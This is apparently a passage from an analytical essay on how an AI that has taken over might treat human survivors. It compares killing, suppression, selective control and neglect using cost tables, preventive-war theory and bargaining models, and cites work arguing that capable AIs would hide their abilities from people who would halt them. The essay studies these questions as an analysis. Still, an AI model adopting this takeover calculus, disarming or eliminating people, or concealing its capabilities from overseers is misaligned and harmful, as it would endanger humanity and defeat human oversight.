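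In both of these cases, the choice is between neglect and some kind of prevention. If selective control is instead compared with suppression and the two are equally safe, danger doesn't affect the choice, and the AI picks selective control if *b* is greater than the extra resources needed to run it. Even if those were the full six parts in 100 trillion that three police robots per person would use, that would be equivalent, on Christiano's comparison, to humanity spending $6 a year in total.

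If suppression is somewhat safer, an AI might choose it. Suppose selective control leaves a one-in-a-billion risk and suppression leaves half that. With everything at stake, the extra safety is worth half a billionth, so an AI whose *b* is below that would shut the foundries. With only the solar system at stake, the extra safety is worth about one part in 10³⁰, and almost any concern for how people live outweighs it. The case for suppression therefore weakens as the AI spreads.

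### Which numbers change the answer

The next table shows a starting case in which everything is at stake, with figures in billionths of the AI's total value. The running costs and the danger under selective control are Christiano's limits, and the other figures are invented.

| Policy | Running cost | Danger left | Value forfeited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
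| Reactive defence | 0.001 | 100 | 0 | 100.001 |
| Selective control | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 1.001 |
| Industrial suppression | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.501 |
| Killing | 0.001 | 0 | 11 | 11.001 |

Selective control comes out best, though confinement would have the same total if its border leaked as rarely as the inspectors made mistakes. The following table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

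| Change | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Survivors left alone are ten times as dangerous, or a tenth as dangerous | Selective control |
| Every running cost is 100 times as high | Selective control |
| Selective control leaves ten times as much danger | Industrial suppression |
| The AI values human industry a tenth as much | Industrial suppression |
| The AI places no value on humans or their industry | Killing |
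| Only the solar system is at stake, and prevention takes the same share of everything | Neglect |
| Only the solar system is at stake, and prevention takes a trillionth of the solar system | Selective control |

The arguments about compute, salvage and river valleys are mostly about how dangerous survivors would be if the AI left them alone. Within wide limits, the degree of danger doesn't affect the choice between suppression and selective control. Once the danger is great enough to justify guards, the choice depends on how much more would get past inspectors than past a general ban, and whether stopping it is worth more to the AI than human industry. Neither Soares nor Christiano estimated how much more would get past inspectors.

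The totals also leave out the value to the AI of being able to change its mind. If it restrains people now, it can still kill them later, but it can't undo killing them. Suppose it sees a 1% chance that it will eventually meet aliens who would give it 1,000 billionths in exchange for living humans. That chance alone is worth ten billionths, the whole value of *a* in the table.

### Preventive war

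Political scientists have studied when it is rational to attack an opponent who isn't yet dangerous. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies their work to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He begins with a bargaining model that James Fearon published in 1995, in which two sides want the same resources and can either fight over them or divide them. Because fighting destroys some of the resources, there should always be a division that both sides prefer to fighting. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both gain from any split that gives each more than 40%.

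Rational opponents may still fight if they disagree about who would win. They may also fight if one can't trust the other to keep a bargain, which can happen even when each knows exactly how strong the other is. Fearon and Robert Powell traced this problem to shifts in power.

In an invented example, two sides have 100 units to divide now and another 100 later. A war destroys a tenth of whatever they are fighting over, and the winner of a war now keeps what is left from both periods. The stronger side has a 95% chance of winning now but only a 50% chance later. If it attacks now, it can expect 171 units. If it waits, it can get at most 155, which is all 100 units now and 55 later, because the other side will by then be able to expect 45 from a war and won't accept less. So the stronger side attacks. Both sides would do better if the weaker side could commit to taking only 20 units later.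 The stronger side would then get 180, and the weaker side would get 20 instead of the 9 it can expect from a war now. But nothing would hold the weaker side to its promise once it was strong enough to break it.

Goldstein focuses mainly on the period before a takeover, when AIs are growing stronger and people might strike first. After a takeover, survivors who rebuild are the ones growing stronger, at least relative to where they started, and the AI has to decide whether to act before they can bargain for more.

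The theory applies better to a weak AI that still has something to fear than to one with overwhelming power. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power because a vastly stronger one would lose almost nothing by fighting. He compares such cases to people stepping on anthills. In Fearon's model, each side's reason to prefer peace is the damage a war would do. If crushing a revolt would use up a trillionth of the AI's resources, a peace treaty can save it at most a trillionth of them.

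The size of the shift matters too. Jack Levy, whom Goldstein quotes, argued that the motive for preventive war is much weaker if the challenger has limited room to grow and is unlikely to overtake the leader. Survivors confined to Earth's sunlight could never catch up with an AI that had the rest of the Sun's output.

According to Goldstein, Fearon also argued that rational opponents can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, while sudden jumps are more dangerous. An AI would have plenty of time to revise its terms with a valley that took decades to get from a blast furnace to a power grid, but it might have none if a group switched on a salvaged AI. Some bargains are also hard to reach because the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Goldstein mentions the Golan Heights, high ground that would have given a military advantage to whichever country held it. Chips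 would similarly be a source of power for survivors, though trams mostly wouldn't. On each of these points, preventive-war theory gives an AI more reason to control computing hardware than to control industry.

### When the AI can't see clearly

In most of these models, power shifts on its own. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts happen because a state has chosen to invest in weapons. If its enemies are sure to detect the investment, they can threaten to attack as soon as it begins. The state knows this and doesn't invest, so there is no war. If the investment might go undetected, the state may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret. Its enemies know this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

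An AI with good sensors would be in the first situation. It could allow foundries and hospitals, threaten to destroy any attempt to build a rival, and seldom have to carry out the threat. An AI with poor sensors might strike on suspicion. Suppose that bombing a workshop would lose it a trillionth of what it values, counting any concern for the people inside, and that a finished rival would lose it a millionth. It should then bomb any workshop with more than a one-in-a-million chance of hiding a rival, unless it could take a closer look at a smaller loss. A state would want much better evidence before attacking a country that could hit back.

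If the AI bombed everything above a certain level of technology, it would see even less of what survivors were doing. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any highly capable AI they recognised, then under certain conditions every such AI would hide its abilities, including those that wish people well. Hiding is worthwhile if the effort is less than the value of carrying on multiplied by the chance of not being caught. The same reasoning applies to survivors. If a workshop is worth ten units to a village and the AI would detect 30% of hidden workshops, the village should hide it whenever the effort is less than seven units. Harmless villages would do this as readily as dangerous ones, so a hidden workshop would no longer be evidence of a plot.

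Limited containment may work better than either war or trust. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising one shares its interests. If the declining state contains the rising one slightly, the rising state has less to gain by pretending to be friendly. Its friendly behaviour then becomes more believable, and the declining state doesn't need to attack even when the shift in power is large. Selective control is containment of this kind. But the model also implies that preventive war can be rational when the two sides know their goals are incompatible, and survivors who hope to win back the universe can hardly hide that they want what the AI has.

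### Whether survivors could make a credible promise

Survivors might offer never to build a rival if the AI leaves them alone. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, under present law, people and AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both lose if both attack. They argue that a contract not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach.

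Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them. People could then give AIs computing power in exchange for, say, a cure for a cancer, and each small trade would make the next one worth waiting for. Peace could eventually be worth far more to both sides than victory. Salib and Goldstein add that once AIs have property, the law can deter them by threatening to take it away. They concede that both sides might still attack if each expected the other to.

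Survivors would need to offer the AI something it wants. Salib and Goldstein think that people could remain useful long after AIs surpass them at every task, because an AI might prefer to use its own chips for more valuable work. But they set aside AIs powerful enough to need nothing from humans and risk nothing by destroying them. Mohseni adds that being useful isn't enough. If human cooperation adds 1% to an AI's output, an AI that doesn't care about people will give up at most 1% of its resources in return, and that may be less than they need. If several groups offer the same thing, they will undercut each other and the AI will give up even less. Ten villages that all repair the same cables would each get no more than they could have had without a deal.

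When an AI no longer needs the survivors, their only bargaining power is the harm they could do to it. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them as well off as before only if a conflict would lose it a larger share of its output than the share of resources they need. Humans now use about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's energy output. By that measure, survivors could in principle regain their old standard of living by threatening an expected loss slightly larger than that. But an AI that takes the threat seriously enough to give up resources for peace also has a reason to destroy the survivors' means of attack, since it would then be safer and could keep those resources. Mohseni advises people to keep the ability to inflict losses on AIs, but a controlling AI would want to take that ability from them.

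A promise to give up AI would also have to outlast the conditions in which survivors made it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries if AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. To be credible, a US commitment would have to survive the temptations of greater power and possible changes in the country's intentions. Survivors would have trouble with both, because a promise made by farmers with hand tools may mean little once their society has chip factories, and their grandchildren may want the AI they gave up. A single group could also break the promise for everyone by building AI.

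The AI could rely on a promise it could check. Survivors could hand over every chip they found, use only sealed computers, and admit inspectors to their laboratories and factories. This would be selective control with the survivors' consent, and it would save the AI some effort in dealing with sabotage and concealment. The survivors would still have to trust the AI not to kill them once they had handed everything over. If they expected to be killed anyway, they would have nothing to lose by building a rival in secret.

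The AI might be able to reassure survivors by letting them keep something it could have taken. But they couldn't inspect the AI or punish it for breaking its word, as it could with them. They would be relying on it to have some lasting reason to keep them alive.

### Conditions that favour each policy

| Policy | The AI is most likely to choose it if |
|---|---|
| Killing | It places no value on people, or wants them gone, and killing them loses it less than restraining them |
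| Industrial suppression | It wants people alive but hardly cares how they live, they have already lost their industry, and a general ban prevents dangers that its inspectors would miss |
| Selective control | It cares at least slightly how people live or needs what they make, and it can control the chips and laboratories that a rival or weapon would require |
| Confinement | It can guard the border against signals as well as vehicles, and has little to lose inside |
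| Reactive defence | Threats develop slowly and visibly, and it can defeat a finished weapon or a running AI |
| Neglect | Survivors can't take much that it values, or guarding them would use something it needs elsewhere |
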